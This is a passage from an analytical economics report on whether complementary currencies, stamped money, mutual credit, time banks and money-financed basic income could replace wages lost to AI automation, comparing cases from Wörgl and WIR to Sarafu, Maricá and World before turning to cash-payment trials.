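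The timing of the charge matters. According to the Cleveland Fed (2008), some issuers printed no dates on their scrip and required a stamp each time somebody spent it. This taxed spending and let people hoard for free, the opposite of what Gesell intended.

Keynes, in *General Theory of Employment, Money and Interest*, called the idea behind stamped money "sound". He thought the money rate of interest could hold back investment, and that a charge on money would lower that rate. But he pointed out that people could avoid the charge on banknotes by holding bank deposits, foreign money, jewellery or gold. A government could extend the charge to bank deposits, but Rösl, Seitz and Tödter, in *Doing away with cash?*, estimate that a negative interest rate of 3 percentage points on cash, with lower interest on bank deposits and similar assets, would cause a net loss of €62 billion in the euro area.

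Rösl doubts that demurrage can raise spending permanently, even if people have no such substitutes. People pass the money on faster but also hold less of it, and the two effects offset each other. He also argues that hoarding is a serious problem only when prices are falling or about to fall. At other times inflation already reduces the value of cash, and at the recent US rate of 3.7 percent, people holding it lose nearly as much as they would pay for Gesell's stamps.

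Demurrage is therefore a reasonable tool for a deep slump, especially when the central bank can't lower interest rates further. It would do little for the translator, because if her former clients spent their money faster, they would probably buy more machine translation.

### Mutual credit with three members

Mutual credit needs no notes or stock of money because members record what they buy and sell in a shared ledger, usually at prices in national money. Each sale adds to the seller's balance and subtracts the same amount from the buyer's, so the balances always sum to zero.

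Suppose Anna is a baker, Ben is a plumber and Clara is the translator. Each has a balance that starts at zero and may fall to −200.

| Trade | Anna | Ben | Clara | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben repairs a pipe in Anna's bakery for 100 | −100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben buys bread from Anna for 60 | −40 | +40 | 0 | 0 |
| Clara buys bread from Anna for 120 | +80 | +40 | −120 | 0 |
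| Ben repairs Clara's sink for 80 | +80 | +120 | −200 | 0 |

The system let Anna get her pipe repaired without a bank loan when she had no euros to spare, and Ben found work. If both had been idle for lack of customers with cash, the trades left them both better off.

Clara has received 200 worth of bread and plumbing and has sold nothing. She has reached her limit and can't buy anything more until somebody buys from her. The time this takes is

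months until the limit = credit limit / (monthly purchases − monthly sales)

With a limit of 200 and purchases of 50 a month, Clara reaches the limit in four months if she sells nothing and in ten months if she sells 30 a month. A higher limit would delay this but increase the loss to the others. Anna and Ben can keep trading with each other, but together they hold 200 credits that only Clara's work can redeem. If she leaves the network, they have in effect given her 200 worth of goods and services.

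*Taking Moneyless Exchange to Scale* (Greco, 2013) describes the same problem in local exchange trading schemes (LETS), community networks that use mutual credit. These schemes typically give every member the same credit limit, although most members offer sidelines such as guitar lessons or pet care. If a food shop and a car mechanic join, everyone buys from them. The shop and the mechanic soon have large balances and little to spend them on, so they stop accepting credits.

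Greco's solution is to give most of the credit to businesses with proven sales, up to about three months' worth of those sales. These businesses would spend first, by paying suppliers and staff in credits, and most other members would have to earn credits before they could spend them. He judges an account by how many days of sales would clear its debt. A member who owes 200 and sells 25 a day needs eight days, which is fine, but a member who owes 200 and sells nothing will never clear the debt. This is sensible advice for keeping a network running, but it means that people with nothing to sell get almost no credit.

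Many poor people also hesitate to use the credit they have. Every account in a LETS starts at zero, so somebody has to go into debt to make the first trade. In *LETS get real*, Aldridge and Patterson (2002) found that members who were already struggling with debts in pounds were reluctant to take on another, even though the scheme charged no interest. They also had to spend ordinary money on telephone calls, travel and childminding to trade.

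Anna can't live on credits either. If a loaf sells for €4 and she spends €2.50 of that on flour, electricity and the rent for her shop, she can accept at most €1.50 in credits without running short of euros. The power company needs euros to buy fuel and equipment from firms outside the network. Her landlord might accept some credits to spend on repairs, but has to pay the mortgage and taxes in euros. Both could accept more credits if their suppliers joined the network, but it would then need to be nearly as large as the national economy.

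### Time credits and Twin Money

In a time bank, an hour of anybody's help earns one credit, whatever its market price, and that credit buys an hour of anybody else's help. A member who drives a neighbour to hospital and back in two hours can later ask for two hours of gardening. *Tackling social exclusion with community currencies (2012)* describes time banks as a successor to LETS that overcomes many of the obstacles LETS faced, partly because a broker matches people who need help with people who can give it.

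Valuing everyone's hours equally favours people whose work is poorly paid. A cleaner who normally earns €12 an hour can exchange an hour of work for an hour with an accountant who normally charges €100, but the accountant then has good reason to offer dog walking instead of accounting. Time credits can recognise unpaid work and help people exchange it, but they buy only other members' services, and a carer also needs food and somewhere to live.

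A recent proposal tries to solve this problem by bringing in the state. Massó, in *Designing monetary infrastructures for the common good*, suggests a digital currency called Twin Money, which people would earn through care, community work or looking after the environment. It would work as follows:

1. Someone volunteers for useful work, and a public authority certifies it.
2. The person receives Twin Money, worth one euro per unit in a country that uses the euro. The state records it as public debt.
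3. The person spends it on ordinary goods and services, but can't save it up, give it away or exchange it for euros.
4. The business that receives it reports it to the state, which pays the business in euros. The units then cease to exist.

Massó's design has no explicit rule about who must accept Twin Money. It may not need one, since a supermarket that could quickly exchange every unit for a euro would have little reason to refuse. If the state paid late or only in part, shops would probably charge more in Twin Money or refuse it. Massó mentions only companies and institutions as recipients, so it isn't clear whether a private landlord could redeem it.

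According to Massó, the funding doesn't come from taxes, because certified work itself creates the money. This is true only until somebody spends it. Suppose a man receives 600 units for looking after his mother and spends them on groceries. The supermarket has handed over €600 worth of food, and the state owes it €600. The state has to raise this money through taxes or borrowing, or have a central bank create it, which no single government in the euro area can order. Other people then pay for the food through higher taxes or prices, unless farms and shops had idle capacity.

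Twin Money is therefore very close to the public wages in Marienthal, except that people can't save it. Another difference is that people would choose their own work and hours, without an employer. This makes the cost hard to control, because the amount issued depends on how many people volunteer. If a million people each claimed 20 hours a week at €10 an hour, the state would owe €10.4 billion a year. Many of them would already be doing the work unpaid, so the payments would raise carers' incomes by much more than they increased the amount of care. Massó leaves open which activities would qualify and how officials would check them.

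### New money paid out as a basic income

A government could also give new money to everyone, whether or not they work. In April 2026 the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote that federal cheques for a "universal high income" were the best response to unemployment caused by AI. *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Musk expects AI and robots to increase production so much that prices could fall, and that economists reject his solution. *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) reports that he repeated the idea in June. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Amodei's more conventional suggestion that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could finance a basic income.

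A payment financed by taxes moves spending power from some people to others, whereas newly created money adds to what everyone already has. The amounts would be large. The United States had 340 million people in 2024, according to WCBM's *US population growth slows in 2025 as immigration declines, census estimates show*, and 73.1 million of them were under 18, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025). That leaves 266.9 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost

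266.9 million × $12,000 ≈ $3.2 trillion a year

The payments would equal almost 10 percent of GDP, which was about $32.5 trillion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*).

Whether new money raises output or prices depends on how much more the economy can produce. Suppose people spend $100 a year on 100 units of goods, and the government then gives them another $10, which they also spend.

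| Situation | Total spending | Units sold | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $100 | 100 | $1.00 |
| New money, with idle workers and machines | $110 | 110 | $1.00 |
| New money, with the economy at full capacity | $110 | 100 | $1.10 |
| Automation raises output, no new money | $100 | 110 | $0.91 |
| Automation raises output, with new money | $110 | 110 | $1.00 |

In a slump, firms can meet the extra demand by rehiring people. When firms are already at full capacity, they can't produce more, so the new money pushes up prices. The people who receive it can still buy more, but anyone whose income or savings stayed the same can buy less, so inflation works like a tax on them.

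The last two rows of the table are the best case for Musk's argument. If automation made goods cheaper, a government could create money without causing inflation. It would also have a good reason to give that money to people with no income, who couldn't buy bread even at half the price without it.

However, the $10 keeps circulating after the first year, and a basic income would add more every year. Suppose a country's money stock equals one year's GDP. Creating another 10 percent of GDP each year would then increase the money stock by about 10 percent a year. If people kept spending money at the same speed, output would have to grow at that rate to keep prices stable.

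US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Even if growth stayed at 4.3 percent, prices in the example would rise by more than 5 percent a year. At that growth rate, if the central bank allowed 2 percent inflation, there would be room for new money worth about 6.4 percent of GDP, or roughly $650 a month per adult.

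That is still too generous, because it assumes that nobody else creates money. Commercial banks create most of it when they make loans, as Massó explains. To make room for the payments, the government would have to restrict bank lending, which would make it harder for people to buy homes and for firms to invest. A Swiss campaign proposed letting only the central bank create money, which it could then have paid directly to citizens, but 75 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2018.

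Prices were not falling in 2026 either. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3 percent in the second quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), and 2.1 percent in the third. Two quarters of data can't disprove a prediction that much more capable machines will lower prices, but a government would be taking a big risk if it created money now because it expected prices to fall later.

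Automation also won't lower all prices equally. It can make software and translation very cheap without creating more land in San Francisco. If people without jobs spend much of their basic income on rent where builders can't add homes, landlords will collect a good part of that income. Falling prices for other goods could keep average inflation low while this happens.

Unlike demurrage and mutual credit, money-financed payments could therefore help the translator, but they can be made in national money, without a new currency. They are well suited to a slump, and could become a modest permanent income if AI made output grow much faster. If growth stayed at its 2026 rate, taxes or borrowing would have to fund most of a $1,000 basic income.

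### Several currencies, or taxes and transfers

One good argument for complementary currencies is that they can make trade more resilient, which does not require new money to create goods. If every firm depends on the same banks, a banking crisis can stop trade between a baker and a plumber who both want to do business. A mutual credit network can keep them trading because it creates credit whenever one member buys from another. Huttunen and colleagues describe alternative means of exchange as a crucial supplement when the conventional system fails.

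A local currency can also keep spending in the area. If people spend half of what they receive with other local businesses, a payment of €100 leads to €200 of local sales in total:

total local sales = first payment / (1 − share spent locally)

If the local share rises to 75 percent, the total is €400. In a town with empty workshops, that could mean more jobs. But much of the gain may come at the expense of neighbouring towns, and if they respond with their own currencies, each town loses customers from the others. Rösl adds that they all lose the benefits of specialising.

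The argument about values is harder to test. A community that rewards someone in its own credits for comforting a dying neighbour shows that it values such help, and some people may help for credits when they would not help for a small sum in euros. Huttunen and colleagues also hope that people who issue and manage a currency together will take a more active role in the economy than they do as consumers.

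Economists usually reply that governments can do most of this more cheaply with the existing currency. In a slump, they can cut taxes, send cheques or build streets. They can also pay benefits to people with nothing to sell and wages to carers, in money that landlords everywhere accept. Rösl asks why supporters of a regional currency who want to help local businesses or charities don't simply give them euros.

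He calculates that the issuers of German stamped currencies took in about 15 percent of the notes' value each year: 8 percent from stamps, 5 percent from redemption fees and 2 percent from interest. They usually promised only 3 percent to good causes, or €3,000 of the €15,000 collected on €100,000 of notes. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the stamps are also meant to speed up spending, and digital ledgers have since removed much of the printing cost. But fees of this size are hard to defend if the aim is to give somebody an income.

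The reply's weak point is its assumption that the government is able and willing to pay. Neighbours can start a time bank without waiting for the government to act, and a government that can't borrow might issue its own parallel currency. Massó describes a proposal by Trond Andresen for a state in a fiscal crisis to pay wages and benefits in electronic money that it accepts for taxes at face value. Businesses would want this money to pay their taxes. But each unit paid in tax replaces a euro the government would otherwise have received, so the scheme is a form of borrowing against future taxes. It could keep people in work during a crisis, but a government facing a permanent fall in wages would still need a permanent source of revenue.

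## What complementary currencies have done in practice

In 1932 the small Austrian town of Wörgl issued the best-known complementary currency. The town hired unemployed people with notes that lost value every month and that people could use to pay their taxes. Cooperatives, volunteers, governments and software companies have since issued many others. Some helped people trade when ordinary money was scarce, but nobody has shown that any of them created many lasting jobs. Two governments use a new currency to pay people a regular income, but the money for these payments comes from oil and a trust fund.

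### Stamped money in Wörgl

When the scheme began, about 350 of Wörgl's 4,300 inhabitants were unemployed, and 200 of them received no benefits. Jeremy September's *A sustainable miracle?* (2026) reports that residents owed the town 118,000 schillings in overdue taxes, more than twice its average annual tax income. The mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, was a follower of Gesell and blamed the slump on money circulating too slowly.

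The town printed notes worth 32,000 schillings and charged holders 1 percent a month, which they paid by buying stamps. It paid relief workers entirely in these notes and paid its regular staff half, later three-quarters, of their wages in them. Shops accepted the notes, and the town hall accepted them for taxes. The local bank exchanged them for schillings for a 2 percent fee.

No more than about 8,000 schillings' worth of notes circulated at once. Even so, the town carried out public works costing about 100,000 schillings, including road repairs, street lighting, a concrete bridge and a ski jump. An emergency credit from the government covered 12,000 of this. If notes paid for the rest, each one must have returned to the town several times in 14 months:

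88,000 / 8,000 = 11

The notes came back so quickly because residents used them to pay overdue taxes, about 79,000 schillings' worth by the mayor's figures. These payments covered much of the cost of the works. Collecting them was a real achievement, since many residents might not have paid otherwise, but at that rate the arrears would have run out in the second year.

Most accounts say that unemployment in Wörgl fell by 25 percent while it rose by 19 percent in Austria as a whole. A museum text published by the regional government, Land Tirol (2012), repeats this figure for Wörgl and treats the success of a dual currency as proven. But the 25 percent leaves out people who lost their jobs in Wörgl during 1933. Ottacher (2007), in *Der Welt ein Zeichen geben*, reports a corrected fall of 11 to 16 percent.

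For a town with 350 unemployed people, that is a fall of 38 to 56. The town employed 20 relief workers at first, 45 after six weeks and 60 after twelve, and its orders gave work to another 30 or 40 people at suppliers. The public works could therefore account for the whole fall in unemployment, even if the notes did nothing else for local business. After the scheme ended, the town dismissed 40 relief workers in October 1933 and another 40 in November. Those 80 dismissals don't fit with a workforce of 60, so at least one figure must be wrong, but the dismissals confirm that the jobs depended on the works.

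The works would probably not have happened without the notes, because the town had no other money for them. But a grant in schillings could have employed the same people. To measure what the stamps added, we would need a similar town that paid for similar works in ordinary money. Ottacher is more favourable, citing an estimate that local firms sold at least 270,000 schillings' worth of additional goods and arguing that the notes put unused capacity to work. He also reports that the stamps brought in only 679 schillings because people avoided the charge by paying their taxes before the end of the month, so the charge mainly sped up payments to the town hall.

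Many people preferred schillings. A municipal secretary recalled that the staff took their pay straight downstairs to the bank and exchanged it, despite the 2 percent fee. Von Muralt, a contemporary observer, put the total exchanged in nine months at 34,500 schillings, more than four times the amount in circulation. September considers 66,300 more likely, because the fee on that sum would produce the 1,326 schillings of income that other sources report. But the table Ottacher reproduces shows that this income also included sales of notes to collectors, so 66,300 is probably too high.

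Even the lower figure matters, because a worker who is paid 100 in notes and exchanges them for 98 schillings the same day has in effect been paid in schillings. Nobody is likely to find out how often this happened, because the town lost many of its accounts in the Second World War and the daily exchange records were destroyed in the 1960s.

The Austrian central bank stopped the scheme in September 1933, after about 170 other mayors had shown interest in copying it, so Wörgl's notes were never tested in normal times. Many American towns issued stamped notes in 1933, but most of these schemes ended within a year. According to the Cleveland Fed, towns used them to make up for lost tax revenue, while civic organisations hoped to promote employment. Loren Gatch found that American local notes did better when people could pay taxes with them. In Wörgl too, being able to pay taxes with the notes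 was probably more important than the stamps.

### Business credit in Switzerland and Sardinia

The Swiss WIR network has lasted much longer. Followers of Gesell founded it in 1934, but it formally gave up his doctrine in 1952. It is now a cooperative bank that lends its own currency to small and medium-sized firms, at interest rates below 1 percent according to Barcelona City Council. Members can spend the credits with one another but can't convert them into francs. According to September, the network had 68,000 businesses in 2009 and a yearly turnover equivalent to 1.6 billion francs, or about 23,500 francs per business.

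Stodder (2009), in *Complementary Credit Networks and Macro-Economic Stability*, found that WIR trade rises when Swiss output falls. In a recession firms run short of francs, so they pay one another in WIR. The Levy Economics Institute (2024) adds that the volume of WIR trade has followed unemployment closely, especially since the early 1970s. Kalinowski (2011), in *Currency Pluralism and Economic Stability*, describes how firms go back to using francs when conditions improve.

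A later paper, *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Spending* (Stodder, 2011), used data on separate industries and found that the extra trade comes from new credit balances rather than from existing credits changing hands faster. This is evidence for mutual credit and against Gesell's diagnosis, since WIR helps by creating more means of payment when firms need them, without charging anyone for holding them.

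These results are good evidence that firms turn to WIR in a slump and find it useful. WIR has presumably saved some jobs, but we can't estimate how many from the correlation between WIR trade and unemployment, because it doesn't show how many firms would have closed without WIR.

Criscione (2022) goes further, describing the stabilising effect on the whole economy as empirically proven. The network's small size makes this hard to believe. Swiss GDP was about 600 billion francs in 2009, and WIR turnover was roughly a quarter of 1 percent of that. If WIR trade rose by 10 percent in a recession, and none of the extra trade would otherwise have happened in francs, it would add 160 million francs of sales, less than 0.03 percent of GDP. The effect could still be important for individual businesses, such as a carpenter who has been refused a bank loan.

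Sardex began in Sardinia in 2010 and took WIR as a model. One credit counts as one euro, members pay no interest, and brokers help them find trading partners. By the mid-2010s, a few thousand firms were trading credits worth tens of millions of euros a year. *Cyclic Motifs in the Sardex Monetary Network* (Iosifidis et al., 2018) found that credits often travelled in closed loops. For example, a hotel might pay a printer, who pays a winemaker, who pays the hotel.

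A loop like this lets three firms trade without euros, but its effect on employment depends on what they would have done otherwise. If the hotel would have bought its wine from the mainland, Sardinia gains a sale that the mainland loses. If it would have bought from the same winemaker in euros, the credits have only replaced the euros. The payment records don't show which would have happened, so they can't be used to estimate how many jobs Sardex created.

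### Sarafu in Kenya

In Kenya, the Grassroots Economics Foundation has run community currencies since 2010, mainly in poor areas where people often have goods to sell but no cash. Users of its digital currency, Sarafu, pay each other by mobile phone. Mattsson, Criscione and Ruddick (2022) published the transactions from January 2020 to June 2021 in *Sarafu Community Inclusion Currency 2020–2021*. About 40,000 people spent nearly 300 million Sarafu in that period. At the nominal rate of one Kenyan shilling per Sarafu, this was worth about $2.7 million, or roughly $4 per user per month.

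Sarafu is also the subject of a randomised trial, which is very rare for complementary currencies. *Community Currencies as Crisis Response* (Mqamelo, 2021) reports that giving people tokens worth $30 raised their monthly income by about $23. The trial mainly tracked Sarafu transactions, so it can't show whether people also earned more shillings. It also compared recipients with people who received nothing, so it can't rule out that $30 in cash would have done as much or more.

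Shopkeepers' reluctance to accept Sarafu limited its use. In a study that September discusses, Kuk, Meyer and Giamporcaro quote a trader who explained that once villagers know you accept Sarafu, "all of them will come with Sarafu and finish your stock". Traders could exchange only half of their Sarafu for shillings each month, so they limited how much they took or charged higher prices in it. Someone with no other income would therefore have been able to buy little with Sarafu when they most needed it, although it did help neighbours trade small amounts during the pandemic.

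### Local exchange schemes and time banks in Britain

British researchers asked unemployed people directly whether a local currency had helped them. In *Bridges into Work?* (2001), Colin Williams and colleagues surveyed the country's local exchange trading schemes (LETS). They estimated that 303 schemes had about 21,800 members and a yearly turnover equivalent to £1.4 million:

£1,400,000 / 21,800 ≈ £64 per member per year

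Adult unemployment benefit was £51.40 a week at the time, so the average member's trade for a year was worth less than nine days of benefit. Registered unemployed members got about 3 percent of their total income from LETS. Nearly two-thirds of them nevertheless said the scheme had helped them cope with unemployment, most likely because they valued the contact, the confidence and the occasional repair more than the income.

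About 5 percent of the members who answered the survey said LETS had directly helped them find a job, and about twice as many said it had helped them develop self-employment. About a third of members replied, and satisfied members may have been more likely to do so. The survey also can't show how many would have found the same job without the scheme. Some unemployed people stayed away because they feared the authorities would count credits as earnings and cut their benefits.

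Time banks attracted more people outside the labour market, partly because the government exempted time credits from this rule. In *The Time of Our Lives*, Gill Seyfang and Karen Smith (2002) found 36 active time banks with an average of 61 members, who had exchanged about 29 hours each since joining. At the minimum wage then, £4.10 an hour, 29 hours would have been worth about £119. That may be a lot of help for a pensioner who needs someone to change light bulbs and do the shopping, but it is far too little to replace a wage.

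Kanters (2021), in *The money makers*, found that larger city currencies were much better at inspiring people than at producing economic results. Kanters followed three organisations that design local currencies in Britain and the Netherlands, including the one behind the Bristol Pound. Councils and other public bodies subsidised and bought these currencies, and the organisers spent much of their effort trying to keep money from leaving the local economy. The Bristol Pound launched in 2012 and ended its electronic payments in 2020, even though the council accepted it for local taxes.

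### Argentina's barter clubs

The British schemes were small and operated in a fairly prosperous country, but Argentina's barter clubs had to support people in a severe crisis. The first club opened near Buenos Aires in 1995, and members soon began paying one another with paper notes called *créditos*. In December 2001 the government restricted bank withdrawals, and by May 2002 more than a fifth of the labour force was unemployed. Rough estimates put membership that year at as many as 2.5 million.

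For a while the clubs helped their members substantially. Colacelli and Blackburn (2009) used surveys of club members in *Secondary Currency* to estimate that trading in *créditos* brought gains averaging about 15 percent of the average Argentine's monthly income. That is much more than British LETS members gained, and it fits the theory that a local currency is most useful when people have goods and skills but no cash.

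Then most of the clubs collapsed within about a year. Organisers had given new members a starting supply of notes, so the number of notes grew with membership whether or not newcomers brought anything useful to sell, and forgers added more. Food was especially scarce, because farmers and mills needed pesos for fuel and supplies, while many members had only second-hand clothes or home-made goods to offer. Prices in *créditos* soared, and people who had saved notes from earlier sales lost most of their value.

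From 2002 the government also paid about two million unemployed heads of household 150 pesos a month, which gave poor families less reason to use the clubs. Pesos were becoming easier to get at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to forgery and how much to people having pesos to spend instead. The clubs helped most in the months when people had no other money, but later failed to keep the value of their notes stable.

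The WIR network survived several crises partly because it creates credits as loans, usually secured, that firms have to repay. This keeps the number of credits in proportion to what members can sell. These terms also exclude most of the people who relied on the Argentine clubs.

### Public payments in Maricá and the Marshall Islands

A government with enough revenue can avoid this problem by giving people a local currency and promising businesses that they can exchange it for ordinary money. Maricá, a Brazilian city near Rio de Janeiro that earns large royalties from offshore oil, introduced the *mumbuca* in 2013. One mumbuca is worth one real, Brazil's national currency. Residents spend it by card or phone at local businesses, which can exchange it for reais.

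In late 2019 Maricá expanded its payments to about 42,000 low-income residents, more than a quarter of the population, who each received 130 mumbucas a month. It raised the amount to 300 in April 2020 in response to the pandemic. Unlike the currencies of most volunteer schemes, the mumbuca buys ordinary groceries and medicines, because shopkeepers know they can exchange it.

Formal employment held up better in Maricá than in many other Brazilian cities during the pandemic. But the city was also paying self-employed workers the equivalent of the minimum wage and helping small firms pay their staff. Oil revenue also supported other public spending. The city's employment figures therefore reflect the combined effects of the currency, the basic payment, the emergency programmes and the oil-funded spending.

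The mumbuca itself could add much less to local sales than the total paid out in it. Paying 42,000 people 130 reais a month costs about 5.5 million reais. If recipients would have spent 70 percent of a cash payment in Maricá, and the mumbuca raises this to 100 percent, the currency adds about 1.6 million reais a month to local sales. The other 3.9 million would have been spent there even if the payments had been in cash. Some of the 1.6 million would otherwise have gone to shops in neighbouring towns.

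The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 42,000 people, offers a better test of whether people want a new means of payment, because recipients there can choose how they are paid. In November 2025 the government began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter under a programme called Enra. The money comes from a trust fund set up under an agreement with the United States, partly as compensation for nuclear testing. Recipients can be paid by bank deposit, by cheque or through a digital wallet called Lomalo. The wallet holds USDM1, a government bond in US dollars that people can transfer on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger.

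The Stellar Development Foundation, which supports the scheme's blockchain, advertised the launch as the first nationwide basic income on a blockchain. The Pacific news agency PINA reports that about 60 percent of the first payments went to bank accounts and the rest were cheques, and that only about 12 people had signed up for the wallet. Johnson reports in *Marshall Islands digital currency debuts this month in limited form* that the social security office made no wallet payments in that round because the company set up the service late.

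For the second payment, in March 2026, the office expected to serve about 100 wallet users, or about a quarter of 1 percent of the 40,610 total recipients that the Marianas Business Journal reported. The trust fund's rules allow only bank deposits and cheques, so the office had to issue a cheque and then convert it into USDM1. Only a few local businesses were testing the currency, and users could not yet exchange it directly for cash.

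The Marshalls Energy Company (2026) announced that users could buy prepaid electricity through the wallet from late August 2026. Far fewer people collected cheques that month than before, according to the Marshall Islands Journal's *Enra payment distributed*. They may have switched to bank deposits rather than the wallet. A wallet could be valuable on remote atolls where cash arrives by ship, provided people have a phone, a working connection and a shop that accepts the money. PINA cites an expert's warning that the country's internet service is patchy.

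So far, the new medium has added very little to the cash payment, which is more significant in its own right. Nematova and Ryu report in *Beyond Cash* that 40,714 people received $215.85 each in August, but that the payment's effects on work and welfare are still unknown. The programme pays each person about $800 a year, which is too little to show what would happen if a payment had to replace wages.

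USDM1 may matter more to financial firms than to islanders. In December 2026 the Marshall Islands government announced that the bond's registration with the US securities regulator had taken effect (FinWave Japan, *マーシャル諸島、利付の米国債担保オンチェーン国債USDM1のSEC登録が有効と発表*, 2026). Short-term US government debt and cash fully back the bond, and trading firms have already used it as security for loans. The government says it will use the proceeds for public programmes. The bond could bring the country some revenue, but it gives islanders no extra spending power unless the government passes the money on.

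### Private tokens as a basic income

Some private projects try to create a basic income without a government or a trust fund. In Circles, which became active in Berlin in October 2020, every member continually creates a personal currency. Members decide whose currency they trust, and payments travel through chains of people who trust one another. Members can spend Circles on what other members and participating businesses offer, such as food or services.

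*Universal Basic Income in a Blockchain-Based Community Currency* (Avanzo et al., 2023) analyses transactions from the Berlin pilot of Circles, during which the organisers subsidised businesses that accepted the currency. These businesses still needed euros to pay their own bills, but a small cooperative without Maricá's oil revenue can't promise to exchange an unlimited number of tokens for euros. Circles released a new version in 2025, but there is no evidence yet that it provides anyone with a living.

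GoodDollar, launched in 2020 with support from the trading company eToro, lets people claim free tokens every day after a face scan. It planned to fund the tokens with returns on a cryptocurrency reserve. By its own count, hundreds of thousands of people have claimed tokens, but a day's claim has usually been worth a few cents at most. At 5 cents a day, a person would receive about $18 a year. Holders can trade with other users online or exchange the tokens for other cryptocurrencies.

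World, formerly Worldcoin, gives tokens to people who let a device scan their irises to prove that they are unique human beings. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded it, and more than 10 million people had taken part by 2025. crypto.news reports that World presents these handouts as a separate model for payments resembling a basic income. Few shops accept the token, so most holders have to sell it before they can buy groceries.

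The price of World's token fell from more than $11 in March 2024 to about $1 a year later, so the value of 25 tokens fell from about $275 to about $25. Nobody could plan to pay rent with an income that unstable. Regulators in several countries, including Kenya and Spain, have also ordered World to stop scanning people because of concerns about privacy and consent.

A bigger difficulty is who would pay for a full income. If 10 million people each sold $1,000 worth of tokens a month, other people would have to buy $120 billion worth a year. They might for a while if they expected the price to rise, but the issuer keeps creating more tokens, and nobody has to pay taxes in them. A state can fund payments from future revenue, but a private issuer needs either a profitable business or a constant supply of new buyers.

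### Comparing the cases

The table gives the year in brackets for figures that are not recent. "None measured" means that no study has produced a credible estimate, not that the effect was zero.

| Scheme | Backing | Users | Yearly turnover | Who accepted it | Effect on employment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wörgl | Schillings on deposit | A town of 4,300 | Unknown | Shops and the town hall | Unemployment fell 11–16%, probably because of public works | Banned in 1933 |
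| WIR | Members' loans | 68,000 firms (2009) | 1.6 billion francs | Member firms | None measured, but use rises in recessions | Running |
| Sardex | Members' promises | A few thousand firms (mid-2010s) | Tens of millions of euros | Member firms | None measured | Running in the early 2020s |
| Sarafu | Limited exchange for shillings | 40,000 (2020–21) | About $2 million | Neighbours and small traders | None measured | Published data end in 2021 |
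| British LETS | Members' promises | 21,800 (1999) | £1.4 million | Members | 5% said it helped them find a job | A few remain |
| British time banks | Members' time | 2,200 (2002) | Unknown | Members | None measured | Some remain |
| Argentine clubs | Members' trust | Up to 2.5 million (2002) | Unknown | Members | None measured, but incomes rose | Mostly collapsed by 2003 |
| Maricá | Reais, from oil revenue | 42,000 recipients (2020) | At least 66 million reais | Local businesses | Not separable from other programmes | Running in 2025 |
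| Marshall Islands | US government debt and cash | About 100 wallets (March 2026) | Unknown | A few businesses and the power company | Unknown | Expanding |
| Circles | None | A small pilot in Berlin | Unknown | Members and some businesses | None measured | New version in 2025 |
| GoodDollar | Cryptocurrency reserve | Hundreds of thousands of claimants | Unknown | Other users | None measured | Running in 2025 |
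| World | None | Over 10 million (2025) | Unknown | Mainly cryptocurrency buyers | None measured | Running, with bans in some countries |

The most widely accepted schemes are mostly those whose users can exchange the currency for national money or, as with WIR, trade with thousands of other firms. Both features depend on more than the currency's design. In Maricá somebody has to supply the reais, and in Switzerland the members must already be productive businesses when they join.

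Selection probably makes complementary currencies look more successful than they have been. Many people have heard of Wörgl because its scheme seemed to work, while hundreds of currencies that closed after a few months left hardly any data. Members also choose to join. An unemployed woman who signs up for a LETS and offers to repair bicycles may be more energetic than her neighbour, and more likely to find a job with or without the scheme.

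Timing also makes the schemes hard to evaluate, because towns usually introduce a currency when things are at their worst and some improvement is likely anyway. Suppose ten towns adopt a currency when unemployment is 20 percent, and two years later it is 15 percent. If unemployment also fell to 15 percent in ten similar towns without one, the fall is little evidence that the currencies helped. Wörgl's supporters compared the town with Austria as a whole, but not with towns that had equally bad roads and tax arrears but no stamped money.

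If a scheme also gives people something to spend, comparing them with people outside it cannot separate the effect of the currency from the effect of the extra spending money. A trial would need at least three groups: one receiving the local currency, one receiving the same amount in ordinary money and one receiving neither. It should also track businesses in neighbouring areas, to see whether local gains came at their expense. The Marshall Islands could run part of this test by introducing wallet payments on some atolls before others and comparing what people on each could buy.

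## Trials of cash payments

A government could also replace lost wages with the money people already use. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 US pilots of guaranteed income over the past decade. Guaranteed income is regular cash that people can spend as they like and, unlike a basic income, it need not go to everybody.

The most useful trials choose recipients at random, so that the people who miss out form a fair comparison group. Four of the five programmes in the table did this. Alaska pays all its residents, so researchers have to compare it with other states.

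| Place | Who gets the money | Payment | Length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years (2020–23) | 2,000 similar people on $50 a month |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | €560 a month, tax-free | 2 years (2017–18) | About 173,000 other unemployed people |
| Kenya, single grants | Over 10,500 poor households | About $1,000 each | Instalments over some months | Villages without grants |
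| Kenya, basic income | Every adult in 195 villages | About $0.75 a day, or about $500 at once | 2 or 12 years for the daily payment | 100 villages without payments |
| Alaska | Every resident | Usually $1,000–2,000 a year since the mid-1990s | Since 1982, with no end date | A weighted average of other states |

### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* traces the American trial to Sam Altman, who has often argued that people may need a basic income if AI takes over their work. The research organisation OpenResearch led the study, and two non-profits made the payments. Participants' households had an average income of about $29,900 before the trial, so the payments of $1,000 a month raised it by about 40 percent.

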